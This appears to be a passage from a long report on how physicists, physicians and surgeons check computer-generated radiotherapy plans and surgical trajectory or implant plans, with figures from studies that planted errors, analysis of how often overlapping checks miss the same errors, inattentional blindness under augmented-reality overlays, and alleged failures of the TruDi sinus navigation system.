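Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know how many there are. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, built six mock patient charts containing 17 errors, chosen from real incidents for their frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they normally would, and they caught the errors 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). The average hides very large differences:

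| Planted error | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam centre wrong in the X-ray view computed from the scan | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose different from the prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Beam centre wrong in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

A planned dose that differs from the prescription contradicts another part of the chart, but a wrong CT scan may contradict nothing, because the contours, beams and doses are all based on it. The interval for this error is wide because it comes from only six reviews, so physicists may well catch it sometimes. A program like the one Lack and colleagues built can easily catch one form of the error by reading the scanner's name from the image file. The two errors in the beam centre, the point where the beams meet, suggest that the display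 also affects whether reviewers catch an error.

All six charts contained errors, so the study could not show how often physicists reject a sound one.

### Seventy-five seconds per patient

Physicians at chart rounds did somewhat worse than the physicists. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) created treatment plans with clinically significant errors and inserted them at random into a department's weekly meetings. The physicians caught 55% of them.

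In *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*, an editorial on the study, Chera, Potters and Marks (2020) suggest that the meeting's conditions help explain why physicians missed errors. They reviewed about one case every 75 seconds. They caught 75% of the faulty plans shown in the first half hour and 25% of those shown in the last. Some physicians left early for other duties, and residents may have hesitated to contradict their seniors.

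The true rate at ordinary meetings could be lower than 55%, because word of the study spread and the catch rate rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four. It could also be higher, because physicians may scrutinise palliative cases less, and the researchers put most of the errors into those cases to avoid the risk of treating a patient with a faulty plan.

Chera and colleagues argue that the meeting also comes too late. By then someone has spent hours on the plan, or the patient has already started treatment, so people are less willing to suggest changes. They want colleagues to review the contours and the prescription before planning begins. Northwell Health, where Potters works, has done this since 2010. In nearly 12,000 cases over five years, 28% needed a change at that stage. A third of the changes were to the contours of the target or normal tissue, and another third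 corrected a mismatch between the contours and the prescription. The 28% is not an error rate, since some of the changes to contours may have been matters of taste. But the rest of the plan is based on the contours, and a later reviewer has trouble seeing when one is wrong.

### How much do several checks catch together?

Radiotherapy departments rely on more than one reviewer. If two checks miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of errors and fail independently, both miss a share $m_1 m_2$. For example, a physics review that misses 33% of errors and a chart round that misses 45% would together let through about 15%. A third independent check that misses half would reduce this to about 7%.

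The trouble is that the same errors may be hard for everyone. Suppose that no reviewer can see 20% of errors and that each reviewer catches 75% of the rest. Each then catches 60% overall. If two such reviewers failed independently, they would both miss $0.4^2 = 16\%$ of errors. In fact they miss

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25^2 = 25\%.$$

If seven reviewers missed errors independently of one another, less than 0.2% of errors would get past all of them. The true figure is still 20%, because all seven miss the same errors.

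In general, if $M_1$ and $M_2$ equal 1 when the first and second reviewers miss an error and 0 when they catch it,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(M_1, M_2).$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.09. It is positive when both reviewers find the same errors hard to catch, and also when one is less careful because the other has already checked the plan. It can be negative if the reviewers check different things, such as one checking the dose and the other the patient's position. When it is negative, the two checks together catch more errors than independent checks with the same miss rates would.

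The 97% that Ford and colleagues calculated is better read as an upper limit, because it assumes that a check catches every error it could detect. It already allows for overlap between checks, since they counted the incidents that at least one of the seven could detect. On average, four of the 15 checks could have detected each high-severity incident. If each of the four had worked 38% of the time, the rate that Gopan and colleagues found for physics review in 2016, all four would have missed $0.62^4$, or about 15%, of such incidents, even if they failed independently. Where only one check could have detected the error, it would have missed 62% of incidents.

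### Twenty automated prostate plans

Automation changes which errors reach the reviewer. When software draws the contours and makes the plan, people enter only a few inputs, but every later step depends on them. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicists would notice when someone had entered those inputs incorrectly.

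The researchers used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which their team at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is building for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. The user uploads a CT scan and fills in a request form with the targets, prescribed dose and safety margins, and a radiation oncologist approves the form. The software then produces the contours and the plan without further help. The form accepts only values within set ranges, but a value within range can still be wrong for the patient.

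The researchers generated plans for 20 prostate patients, ten typical and ten with unusual anatomy. The clinic's directive specified 60 gray to the prostate, with a margin of 4 millimetres at the back and 6 everywhere else, and a 5-millimetre margin around the pelvic lymph nodes. In five cases the researchers deliberately introduced errors by prescribing 66 gray, using a margin of 3 millimetres all round, or both.

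Five physicists, with three months to ten years of clinical experience, reviewed the plans in their usual planning software. They had the directive but not the request forms or the user guide, and they could run their normal checks. The instructions told them to assume that a physician had already reviewed each plan and did not mention margins as a concern.

The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions by the paper's count, and they never flagged a correct one. However, the paper's text and table give different numbers of wrong prescriptions. The table lists two, which makes 7 catches out of a possible 10, or 70%.

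Margins were another matter. Two physicists did not comment on them at all. The other three caught every wrong margin, but they also flagged many correct ones, with specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%. Converted into counts, with the physicists lettered here for convenience, the results look like this:

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, of 4 | Correct margins flagged, of 16 | Chance of catching all 4 by flagging as many plans at random |
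| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 14 | 63% |
| B | 4 | 11 | 28% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4% |
| D and E | 0 | 0 | – |

The last column shows that a perfect catch rate can mean little. Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and anyone who picked 18 at random would probably have included all four faulty ones. Only physicist C's result is hard to attribute to chance. The three physicists raised 43 objections to margins, of which 12 were correct. A department with reviewers like these would soon learn to ignore such objections. The physicists' results did not visibly differ with experience.

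This failure differs from the one in the mammography experiments, where readers followed a wrong suggestion. In Court and colleagues' study, the software correctly carried out a wrong instruction, and nobody had to resist a suggestion about the margin. Two physicists did not check the margin, and the other three checked it but could not tell that it was wrong.

### Why the dose looked right

The reason a wrong margin is so hard to see is that the software plans for the target it has. It optimises the dose to the planning target volume, and then the dose-volume histogram reports the dose to that same volume. If the volume is too small, the plan can meet every goal and still underdose the tissue that the margin should have included. Court and colleagues measured this by calculating the dose to the target as the directive would have drawn it. The figures are medians, in gray, for the dose that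 at least 98% of the target receives:

| Target | Goal | Target with the wrong margin | Target with the correct margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate | 57.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| Pelvic nodes | 44.65 | 44.9 | 41.8 |

All three targets pass as drawn, but would fail if they were drawn as the directive defines them. A smaller target is, if anything, easier to cover while sparing the bladder and rectum, so the dose figures would not make a physicist suspicious.

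Two of the three physicists who checked margins measured them with their planning software. They found this difficult because the margin surrounds a three-dimensional shape and some of the structures are small. The third expanded the clinical target again and compared the result with the margin in the plan. But two planning programs expand the same shape slightly differently, so one can reasonably expect them to agree only to within about a millimetre. The planted error was one millimetre at the back of the prostate and three millimetres in the other directions, where it should have been easier to detect.

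Court and colleagues tried two cues to help the physicists catch errors. For the second ten patients, the name of the planning target ended in "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". Two of the five physicists still missed the error, even though the name on the screen revealed it. The researchers had deliberately not pointed out the label, and the physicists seem to have ignored it, perhaps because they didn't expect a structure's name to contain that information.

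The second cue was a reference outline, an extra contour 5 millimetres outside the clinical target in every direction. The physicists reviewed the first ten patients again with this outline, but specificity did not improve. Court and colleagues attribute this to differences between the planning programs used to create the reference and the target. The 5-millimetre distance was also unhelpful, because the physicists still had to judge small differences. A correct prostate target would extend a millimetre beyond the reference on most sides and fall a millimetre short at the back, while a faulty one would fall two millimetres short all round. One physicist who had previously ignored margins began flagging them in this round, after the subject had come up.

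The study's reviewers did not see the request form, which is an important limit besides the study's size. A glance at the form would have shown a 3-millimetre margin where the directive required more. The researchers withheld it because they expect many reviewers not to consult it, which is plausible, but the result therefore applies to review of the plan alone and may not hold for physicists who compare the plan with its inputs. The study also left out physicians and therapists, who might have caught some of the errors.

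Court and colleagues seem too confident in arguing that more testing would probably not change their conclusions because the results were negative. Two of the five physicists ignored margins, so the true share could be anywhere between about 12% and 77%. But the figure agrees with an earlier AAPM survey of what physicists check, and margins are hard to measure regardless of the sample. The team's first remedy is to make the error less likely with a new version of the form, which will fill in each clinic's standard margins and warn users who change them.

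### A long checklist and a short one

A checklist could at least have reminded the two physicists who never looked at the margins to check them. Nealon and colleagues had already tried one on plans from the same system. Their first version had 90 items. Eight physicists reviewed ten automated plans in their usual way. Five of the plans contained planted errors, such as treatment of the wrong side of the body. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten more plans with the checklist. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without it and 35 of 40 (88%) with it.

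The physicists always used the checklist second, after reviewing ten similar plans, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also complained that the list was too long and repeated what they already did.

The researchers cut the checklist to 18 items, keeping those aimed at the ways automated plans go wrong, and tested it on 14 medical physics residents. This time they assigned people at random. The residents caught 53% of errors without the checklist and 70% with it, a difference that could be chance ($p = 0.08$). The averages in the paper, 2.9 out of five errors without the checklist and 3.5 with it, imply a smaller gap, 58% against 70%. Several people also dropped out of the checklist group, and those who stayed may have been more diligent.

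The gains varied widely by type of error. When the plan scaled the overall dose too high or too low, physicists caught the error 25% of the time without the long checklist and 75% with it. When the target did not match the intended treatment, their detection rate rose from 50% to 100%. The short checklist could remind residents to check the target but could not teach them what it should be, and their detection rate for that error rose only from 0% to 17%.

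Neither test shows how false alarms changed, even though half of the plans were sound. This matters given the results for margins, because a checklist item reading "check the margins" might lead physicists D and E to judge margins as physicist A did.

### Checking the inputs instead

If errors in the inputs are hard to see in the finished plan, people could approve each input before planning starts. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested three such approvals in the same planning system. Hazard testing means planting errors to see whether users find them. The participants thought they were testing how easy the system was to use.

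Four radiation oncology residents compared request forms with the original prescriptions and caught 75% of the errors. Two of them missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes, which the form showed in a dense list. The researchers rearranged the list by side of the body, which took almost no effort. Five new residents then caught every error, though that is a small sample.

Five radiation therapists reviewed CT scans using six yes-or-no questions. Four caught all three errors. The fifth named every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted and approved all the scans. Reviewers can notice an error and still fail to stop it, which matters when scoring them.

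Physicists rarely caught errors when approving contours. They had to upload the final contours, match the contour names to the system's names, and look through a document showing every slice. The first physicist found one of two planted errors. The researchers then fixed a software bug and simplified the test so that the only planted error was a target with ten slices missing. None of the remaining physicists found it, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

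In the discussion afterwards, several physicists said that contours were not their responsibility and that they were not comfortable questioning the physicians' judgement. Many had also seen the step as a formality before the plan could start. This is an example of the shared failure in the arithmetic above. The person giving the approval assumes that the first layer of defence has worked, so the approval is not an independent second layer. Nealon and colleagues concluded that the step should not count as quality assurance for contours and that the oncologist must review them thoroughly before approving the final plan.

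### When the patient is real

A weakness of all these tests is that they used mock plans, so no patient would suffer from a careless answer. A study at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto suggests that physicians judge machine-made plans differently when a patient's treatment is at stake. Chris McIntosh and colleagues trained a program on the plans of 99 earlier prostate patients and compared its plans for 100 new cases with those of human planners. The oncologists judging the plans did not know which were which, according to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an account by UHN, the hospital network that runs the centre.

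The first 50 patients had already been treated, so the oncologists' choice of plan could not affect their treatment. The oncologists preferred the machine's plan 83% of the time for these patients. The other 50 would receive whichever plan the oncologists chose, and for them the preference for the machine's plan fell to 61%. Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, adds that the share of machine-made plans that oncologists rated clinically acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%.

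McIntosh and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a change in how the physicians perceived the machine's plans. Distrust of AI alone doesn't explain the fall well if the physicians couldn't tell the plans apart, though they may sometimes have guessed which was which from the style. They may also have looked harder at both plans, or given more weight to features that the machine handled less well. The two phases also involved different patients, although their disease was similar.

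The study measured preferences, and a physician can prefer the human plan without finding a fault in the other one. It therefore doesn't show that people catch more errors when a patient is at stake. The detection studies don't settle this either. Physicists caught 67% of planted errors in mock charts and 38% of detectable errors in real ones, the reverse of what one would expect if real patients made reviewers more careful, but the studies involved different errors and counted them differently. After the preference study, the hospital introduced the program gradually, and it now plans most of its prostate treatments with it.

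### Approving a plan with the patient on the table

The reviews described so far take place before the patient comes in for treatment, usually without anyone waiting. In *online adaptive radiotherapy*, the team scans the patient at every session and makes a new plan for that day's anatomy while the patient lies on the treatment table. This can correct for a full bladder or a shrinking tumour, but it leaves only minutes for contouring, planning and review.

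*CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025) describes a typical session on the Ethos system. AI outlines the key organs, and a radiation oncologist corrects the outlines if necessary. The software then adds a preset margin to the target and offers two plans, the original applied to the day's anatomy and a newly optimised one. Presetting the margin removes the daily risk of the entry error that Court and colleagues planted, but a wrong preset would affect every session.

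*Assessing dosimetric benefit from daily online adaptive radiation therapy for esophageal cancer* (2025) reports that the time from scan to approved plan at its clinic averages 19.7 minutes for the prostate and lymph nodes and 21.9 minutes for the cervix. Most of that time is spent on steps other than reviewing the plan. In *Implementing a fully computed tomography-free online adaptive palliative radiotherapy* (2025), which covers 15 patients, the review of the plan and a second scan together took a median of 3 minutes and 17 seconds. When Xu and colleagues asked physicists how long a full manual check of a complex plan takes, the median answer was 73 minutes. These times are not fully comparable, because templates fix much of an adaptive plan in advance and software does some of the checking, but three minutes still gives a reviewer little time to question a plan's premises.

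The team also cannot wait for better evidence. The usual physical test of a plan, which delivers it to a dummy first, is not feasible while the patient is on the table. Delay is also risky, because the bladder keeps filling and the anatomy increasingly differs from the scan.

*Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026) reports an early, partly simulated study in which clinicians chose the new plan in 95% of sessions, although it met more of the listed goals in only 78%. They may favour the new plan by default, but the goals are not equally important, and a plan that does better on the most important one can be the better choice even if it doesn't meet more goals.

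There is also some evidence that physicians follow the AI's contours. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026) notes that people who adjust AI contours of the pelvis tend to differ less from one another than people who draw their own. They could be deferring to the AI, or the AI could usually be right and give everyone a good start. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at cases where the AI is wrong.

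Specialists regard online adaptive radiotherapy sessions as risky. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 possible failures from 11 published risk analyses, in which experts had rated about half of them high-risk. Most of the high-risk failures occurred during the session itself, especially in contouring and in people's interaction with the software. These ratings are expert judgments about possible failures rather than counts of actual ones. After a year of experience with AI-driven adaptation, one department ranked a staffing problem as its top risk, according to *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (2024). When the patient's usual physician was unexpectedly away, a colleague who knew the machine had to approve the patient's contours without knowing details about them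 that the screen did not show.

In *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training*, Forghani, Lammers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 actual incidents from two institutions. In one, someone had accidentally drawn part of a pancreatic target outside the region meant to contain it. Nobody noticed before treatment began, and the team found the error on a scan halfway through the session. If the session had continued to the end, part of the liver would have received the day's full dose of 10 gray.

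In five other incidents, the patient had an arm in the wrong position. In the case that Forghani and colleagues reconstructed, the plan required the left arm to be up, out of the way of the beams. A physics worksheet recorded this requirement and the plan report showed the beams coming from the left, but the team overlooked it and treated the patient with the arm down. The extra dose was too small to matter clinically. The plan was sound, and the error occurred in the treatment room after the offline review was over.

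Incident reports like these don't show how many errors there were in total, so they can't tell us how often reviewers miss errors while the patient is on the treatment table. Researchers could measure that rate without endangering anyone by planting errors in simulated sessions. Forghani and colleagues have rebuilt three of the incidents in an emulator, where teams work through a session using a past patient's scans and the same software they use in the clinic. So far they have used the emulator for training.

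## How do surgeons check a computed trajectory or implant plan?

Surgeons check a computed plan twice. Before the operation, they view the proposed path or implant on a screen and change what they disagree with. During the operation, they must check that the plan still matches the patient's body. A plan can pass the first check and fail the second, like the radiotherapy plan that required the patient's arm to be raised.

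### Matching the scan to the body

Navigated surgery has five steps. The hospital scans the patient, usually with CT or MRI. A surgeon or a program uses the scan to plan the path of a tool or the position of an implant. *Registration* then matches the scan to the patient's body on the operating table. A tracking system follows the instruments, and the surgeon carries out the plan while a screen shows where each instrument is in the scan.

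Dixon, Chan and colleagues compared two displays on a cadaver head in *Three-dimensional virtual navigation versus conventional image guidance*. They scanned the head, outlined important structures on the scan, and attached markers to the head, a probe and an endoscope (a thin camera) so that an optical system could track them. The standard display showed the probe's tip on three cross-sections of the scan.

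To register a scan, the software needs points that it can locate both in the image and on the patient. If $p_i$ is the position of marker $i$ in the scan and $q_i$ its position on the patient, the software looks for the rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert R p_i + t - q_i \rVert^2.$$

It then applies the same rotation and shift to every other point in the scan, including the planned path.

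A small sum means that the markers fit well, but the target may be far from them. If the rotation is wrong by 2 degrees, a point 100 mm from the centre of rotation is off by about 3.5 mm. Someone may also knock the reference marker after registration, which shifts the whole image relative to the patient. Neither error changes the plan on the screen, where the path still runs safely between two blood vessels while the real tool is several millimetres to one side.

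Engineers call the error at the target the *target registration error* and measure it on models and cadavers, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2016) did for a sinus-surgery system in *A Novel Augmented Reality Navigation System*. In a living patient, surgeons usually have to rely on landmarks. They use the tracked probe to touch a point they can see or feel, such as the tip of the nose or a ridge of bone. If the screen shows the probe somewhere else, they register again. One landmark is not enough, because if the registration is rotated around that point, the point still appears in the right place while everything else is shifted. Landmarks near the target give a better check, but the surgeon may not see any until the tool is already close to an artery or a nerve.

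The cadaver trial suggests that this check can be coarse. Thirty-seven surgeons and trainees used the probe and a display to point to six landmarks, including the carotid artery and the optic nerve. Their points were about 6 mm on average from the researchers' reference points. Surgeons who operated often were faster but no more accurate. Some landmarks were areas rather than exact points, so a distance of a few millimetres was not always a mistake. But surgeons who locate a landmark this loosely cannot use it to detect a registration error of 2 or 3 mm. A robot that stops the tool at the edge of the planned zone doesn't help either if it uses the same registration to locate the zone. The surgical safety checklist can confirm the side of the body but cannot detect a 3 mm shift.

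Planners allow for such errors with a safety margin. EpiNav, a University College London program that plans paths for electrodes in the brain, is designed to keep them at least 3 mm from blood vessels. Vakharia, Sparks and colleagues (2019), in *Computer-Assisted Planning for Stereoelectroencephalography (SEEG)*, chose this distance because only about 1% of electrodes end up further than that from the planned path. Their patients received 9.6 electrodes on average, so about 9% of patients would have at least one electrode that far off if the errors were independent. But a registration error moves all of a patient's electrodes together, so errors this large probably affect fewer patients but several electrodes at a time.

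Even with perfect registration, the tool can stray from the planned path. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* lists causes including soft tissue that presses on the instrument and bone whose shape makes the tool slide off its starting point. The scan may also show the body in an unsuitable position for planning. In *Preoperative difference between 2D and 3D planning*, Pflüger, Pedrazzini and colleagues (2024) compared the angle of the leg on a standing X-ray with its angle on a CT scan taken without weight on the leg. The more the two angles differed, the further the result of a knee replacement tended to be from the plan.

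### How often surgeons change a plan

Surgeons often change computed plans, but how often depends on the software and the surgeon. Some of the clearest cases of necessary changes come from spinal surgery. Surgeons stabilise the spine by driving screws through the pedicles, narrow bridges of bone beside the spinal canal. Scherer, Kausch and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Planning Tools for Lumbar Pedicle Screws*, ran two planning programs on the scans of 50 patients who needed 256 screws in total, and two of the team's spine specialists judged the results.

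A commercial program that matches each spine to a standard atlas produced no plan for 48 of 256 screws. Of the 208 it did plan, 93 needed revision, mostly because the screw would have broken through the front of the vertebra, where it could injure a large blood vessel. The team's own deep-learning program needed revision for only 15 of the 256. The specialists may have favored their own team's program, but whether a screw would break through the front of a vertebra is largely a factual question.

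Many differences between plans are harmless, though. When two experienced surgeons independently planned the same screws, their plans differed by an average of 4.9 mm at the screw head, yet all of their screws received the top grade for fit.

*Agreement Between Automated Pedicle Screw Planning and Surgeon-Selected Implant Dimensions* (Herkner, Hans and colleagues, 2026) compares automated plans, saved before a surgeon could edit them, with the screws that surgeons later implanted, for 351 pairs of screws in 103 patients. The implanted screws were on average 0.75 mm thicker than planned. The average length was almost the same, but individual lengths typically differed by 5 mm, a common step between screw sizes.

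Scans after the operations showed one screw that had breached the bone, and no patient needed a screw replaced. The edited plans were therefore safe, but nobody knows how the unedited ones would have turned out. Herkner and colleagues suggest that the program may round the diameter down to protect the bone, while surgeons may want a thicker screw for a better grip. In *Performance evaluation of an AI-based preoperative planning software application*, a different program chose thicker screws than surgeons did. Its screws averaged 7.4 mm in diameter, compared with 6.1 mm for those that surgeons had placed freehand in the same patients. Surgeons with the same preferences might therefore make one program's screws thicker and the other's thinner.

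In knee replacement, the manufacturer often plans the size and position of the implant from a scan, and the surgeon edits and approves the plan. The manufacturer then makes disposable guides that fit onto the patient's bones and show where to cut. *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 45 operations in which 91% of the default plans needed changes.

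That figure could describe bad plans or particular surgeons. To separate the two, one can give several surgeons the same plans, as Schoenmakers, Theeuwen and colleagues (2020) did in *High intra- and inter-observer reliability of planning implant size*. Four senior surgeons each edited the same 40 default plans three times, in random order and without seeing their earlier edits. The table gives the number of plans in which each surgeon changed a setting:

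| Setting | Surgeon 1 | Surgeon 2 | Surgeon 3 | Surgeon 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth of the cut in the shinbone | 36 | 40 | 1 | 19 |
| Sideways position of the shinbone implant | 37 | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| Size of the shinbone implant | 13 | 10 | 7 | 33 |
| Size of the thighbone implant | 8 | 5 | 14 | 25 |
| Slope of the shinbone implant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One surgeon changed the depth of the cut in all 40 plans, and another changed it in only one. The surgeon who changed every plan made 40 unnecessary changes if the default depth was right, and the one who changed a single plan missed 39 errors if it was wrong. Both depths may also have been acceptable, since surgeons disagree about how best to align a knee.

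*Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, a review, reports that the hip socket component fitted in 66% to 90% of cases with AI planning and 30% to 57% with manual planning. These figures are evidence of the plans' quality but don't show how often surgeons change them.

Surgeons also change plans after the operation has begun. Schoenmakers and colleagues cite rates of 23% for MRI-based knee guides and 36% for CT-based ones. Surgeons made most of these changes because the plan for the shinbone matched the actual knee poorly. *B-onic Platform* reports a rate of 3.6% (11 of 308 cases) at a hospital that checks its plans in extended reality before operating, down from 12.2% before the hospital adopted the platform. Better plans or greater trust in them could explain the fall.

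### Corrections, preferences and noise

An edit rate alone doesn't show how well surgeons catch errors. If a share $p$ of plans is faulty, and a surgeon changes a share $s$ of the faulty plans and a share $f$ of the sound ones, the edit rate is

$$e = ps + (1 - p)f.$$

A 30% modification rate could mean that 30% of plans were faulty and the surgeon corrected them all. It could also mean that 10% were faulty, and the surgeon missed half of those and changed 28% of the sound plans.

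Repeated edits give some idea of whether a change reflects a stable preference. When the knee surgeons changed the depth of the cut, they made the same change each time in 54 of 96 cases. When they changed the sideways position of the shinbone implant, they did so in only 2 of 77 cases. Most of the differences were a millimetre or less, and the sideways position was adjusted in finer steps, which makes exact matches rarer. Still, many of these edits look more like noise than corrections of errors.

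Agreement between surgeons can also be misleading. No surgeon changed the slope of the shinbone implant, so their agreement on it was perfect by the study's measure. Schoenmakers and colleagues point out that a high score can mean that surgeons made the same change or that they made none. The score would have been just as high if the default slope had been wrong and nobody had noticed.

Planning software can also reduce edits by learning what each surgeon likes. Lambrechts and colleagues collected 5,409 default knee plans and the versions that 39 surgeons had approved. They trained separate models for each surgeon on 70% of that surgeon's cases and tested them on the rest. The default plans were an average of 7.13 corrections away from what the surgeon had approved, and the AI plans 3.76. (A correction here is one step of half a millimetre, half a degree or one implant size, so moving an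 implant by 2 mm counts as four.)

This could save surgeons time, but it doesn't show that patients would get better knees. If a surgeon habitually makes a poor choice, the model will learn it, and the surgeon will then have no reason to edit the plan. The surgeons never reviewed the AI plans either. The researchers, some of whom work for the planning company Materialise, compared the AI plans with edits that surgeons had already made to the default plans. A surgeon who started from the AI plan might have made different edits.

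Brain electrodes raise a harder question, because surgeons' edits there made the plans worse by the software's own measure. Before some epilepsy operations, surgeons insert around ten thin electrodes through the skull to find where the seizures start. They can't see the surface of the brain, and about one patient in 29 has a haemorrhage. EpiNav scores the risk of each path by measuring the distance $d_i$, in millimetres, from each of $N = 128$ points along it to the nearest blood vessel, up to 10 mm. In effect,

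$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{10 - d_i}{7} \quad \text{if every } d_i > 3,$$

$$R = 1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d_i \le 3}\frac{3 - d_i}{3} \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

A path that stays 6.5 mm from the nearest vessel scores 0.5, and a path that comes within 3 mm of a vessel at even one point scores at least 1.

Vakharia and colleagues used the program to plan 125 electrodes in 13 patients. The unedited plans had an average risk score of 0.90. The average was 0.96 after surgeons chose among the program's alternatives, and 1.01 after they made fine adjustments. The average minimum distance to a vessel fell from 2.76 mm to 2.23 mm. Because the score jumps when a path comes within 3 mm of a vessel, a minority of the electrodes could account for most of the increase.

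The surgeons may have made the plans riskier, or they may have had information that the program lacked. The program avoids only the vessels in its map, while a surgeon may see others on the scan. Vakharia and Duncan (2020) write in *Automation Advances in Stereoelectroencephalography Planning* that most computed paths that experts reject run into vessels missing from the map. Moving an electrode away from such a vessel could raise the computed risk score while lowering the actual risk.

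Even this kind of edit may be unnecessary. Vakharia and Duncan describe a study of 354 implanted electrodes in which detailed scans showed 166 conflicts with vessels, typically about 1.3 mm wide, but no haemorrhages occurred. None of the 13 patients with EpiNav plans had a haemorrhage either, but at the usual rate of one in 29 patients, a group that small had a 63% chance of having none.

Outside experts don't agree about what a good electrode path looks like. In another study of 13 patients, neurosurgeons who did not know the source of each path said they would use 62% of EpiNav's paths and 69% of those that surgeons had planned by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers rejected about three in ten of the hand-planned paths, even though surgeons had already implanted electrodes along all of them without complications. Patients had about nine electrodes each, so at that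 rate an expert who judged each path independently would accept all of a patient's hand-planned paths only about 4% of the time.

Even a risky path usually causes no bleeding, so a good outcome doesn't prove that a path was well chosen. The experts also have different standards and used different equipment, and a path that suits a robot may not suit a metal frame. In a similar study with other patients, experts accepted 90% of computed paths and 97% of hand-planned ones.

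None of these studies of screw, knee or electrode planning used plans with deliberate errors, so none measures how many errors surgeons miss. They show how often surgeons disagree with a program, which is a poor substitute for the counts of caught and missed errors in radiotherapy.

### Missing what is in plain view

To check guidance against landmarks, surgeons have to pay attention to the patient as well as the display. *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) tested whether augmented reality makes this harder. Surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a cadaver model. Some saw only the camera image, while others also saw outlines of arteries and nerves drawn over it. The researchers had left a screw in view, and the optic nerve hung into the sinus, where a surgeon could injure it.

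The participants with augmented reality steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the camera image alone. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, review this experiment and three similar ones:

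| Task | Unexpected object | Noticed without an overlay | Noticed with an overlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering an endoscope (first experiment) | Screw or exposed nerve | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Steering an endoscope (second experiment) | Screw | 15 of 25, with guidance on a second screen | 8 of 25 |
| Finding an aneurysm in a model head | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 with no guidance, 4 of 10 with guidance on a separate screen | 10 of 30 |
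| Watching a video of an operation | Swab | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |

In the second endoscope experiment, 49 of the 50 participants missed the exposed nerve, whichever display they had. The nerve was harder to see than in the first experiment, but the participants were ear, nose and throat specialists or residents with considerable endoscopic experience.

The overlay may not be the main problem. In the model-head experiment, participants, who had no endoscopic experience, also noticed much less when the guidance was on a separate screen. The video experiment found no clear effect of the overlay, but its participants only had to watch, except for some who also had to count the instruments' movements. Those who counted noticed the swab much less often than the others (3 of 39, compared with 16 of 34). The researchers who ran the video experiment think that overlays did harm in earlier studies because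 using them took extra mental effort.

*Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* notes that overlays can distract surgeons even when registration is perfect, and suggests showing the guidance beside the surgical view instead. The second endoscope experiment gives this some support, although the difference of 15 to 8 could be due to chance. However, *Augmented Reality and Intraoperative Navigation in Sinonasal Malignancies* points out that a separate screen forces surgeons to keep looking away from the patient.

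Most of the groups were small. Hults and colleagues add that three of the experiments included two unexpected objects, and someone who spots one may start looking for others. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but the difference in the first experiment is too large to attribute to chance.

None of the four experiments tested wrong guidance. Surgeons may be better at noticing a mismatch between the display and the anatomy than at noticing a misplaced screw, because they already compare the display with the anatomy as they navigate. A researcher could test this by shifting the registration by a few millimetres on a cadaver and recording which surgeons stop.

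### The TruDi reports

Some reports from real operations allege wrong guidance. TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery, which is done near the brain and the carotid arteries. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

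A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted reports about TruDi to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten patients were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

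Two patients have sued in Texas, alleging that damage to a carotid artery during sinus surgery caused their strokes and that TruDi's AI contributed. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. A lawyer for one patient told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The other patient alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations or see the supporting records, which are under a protective order.

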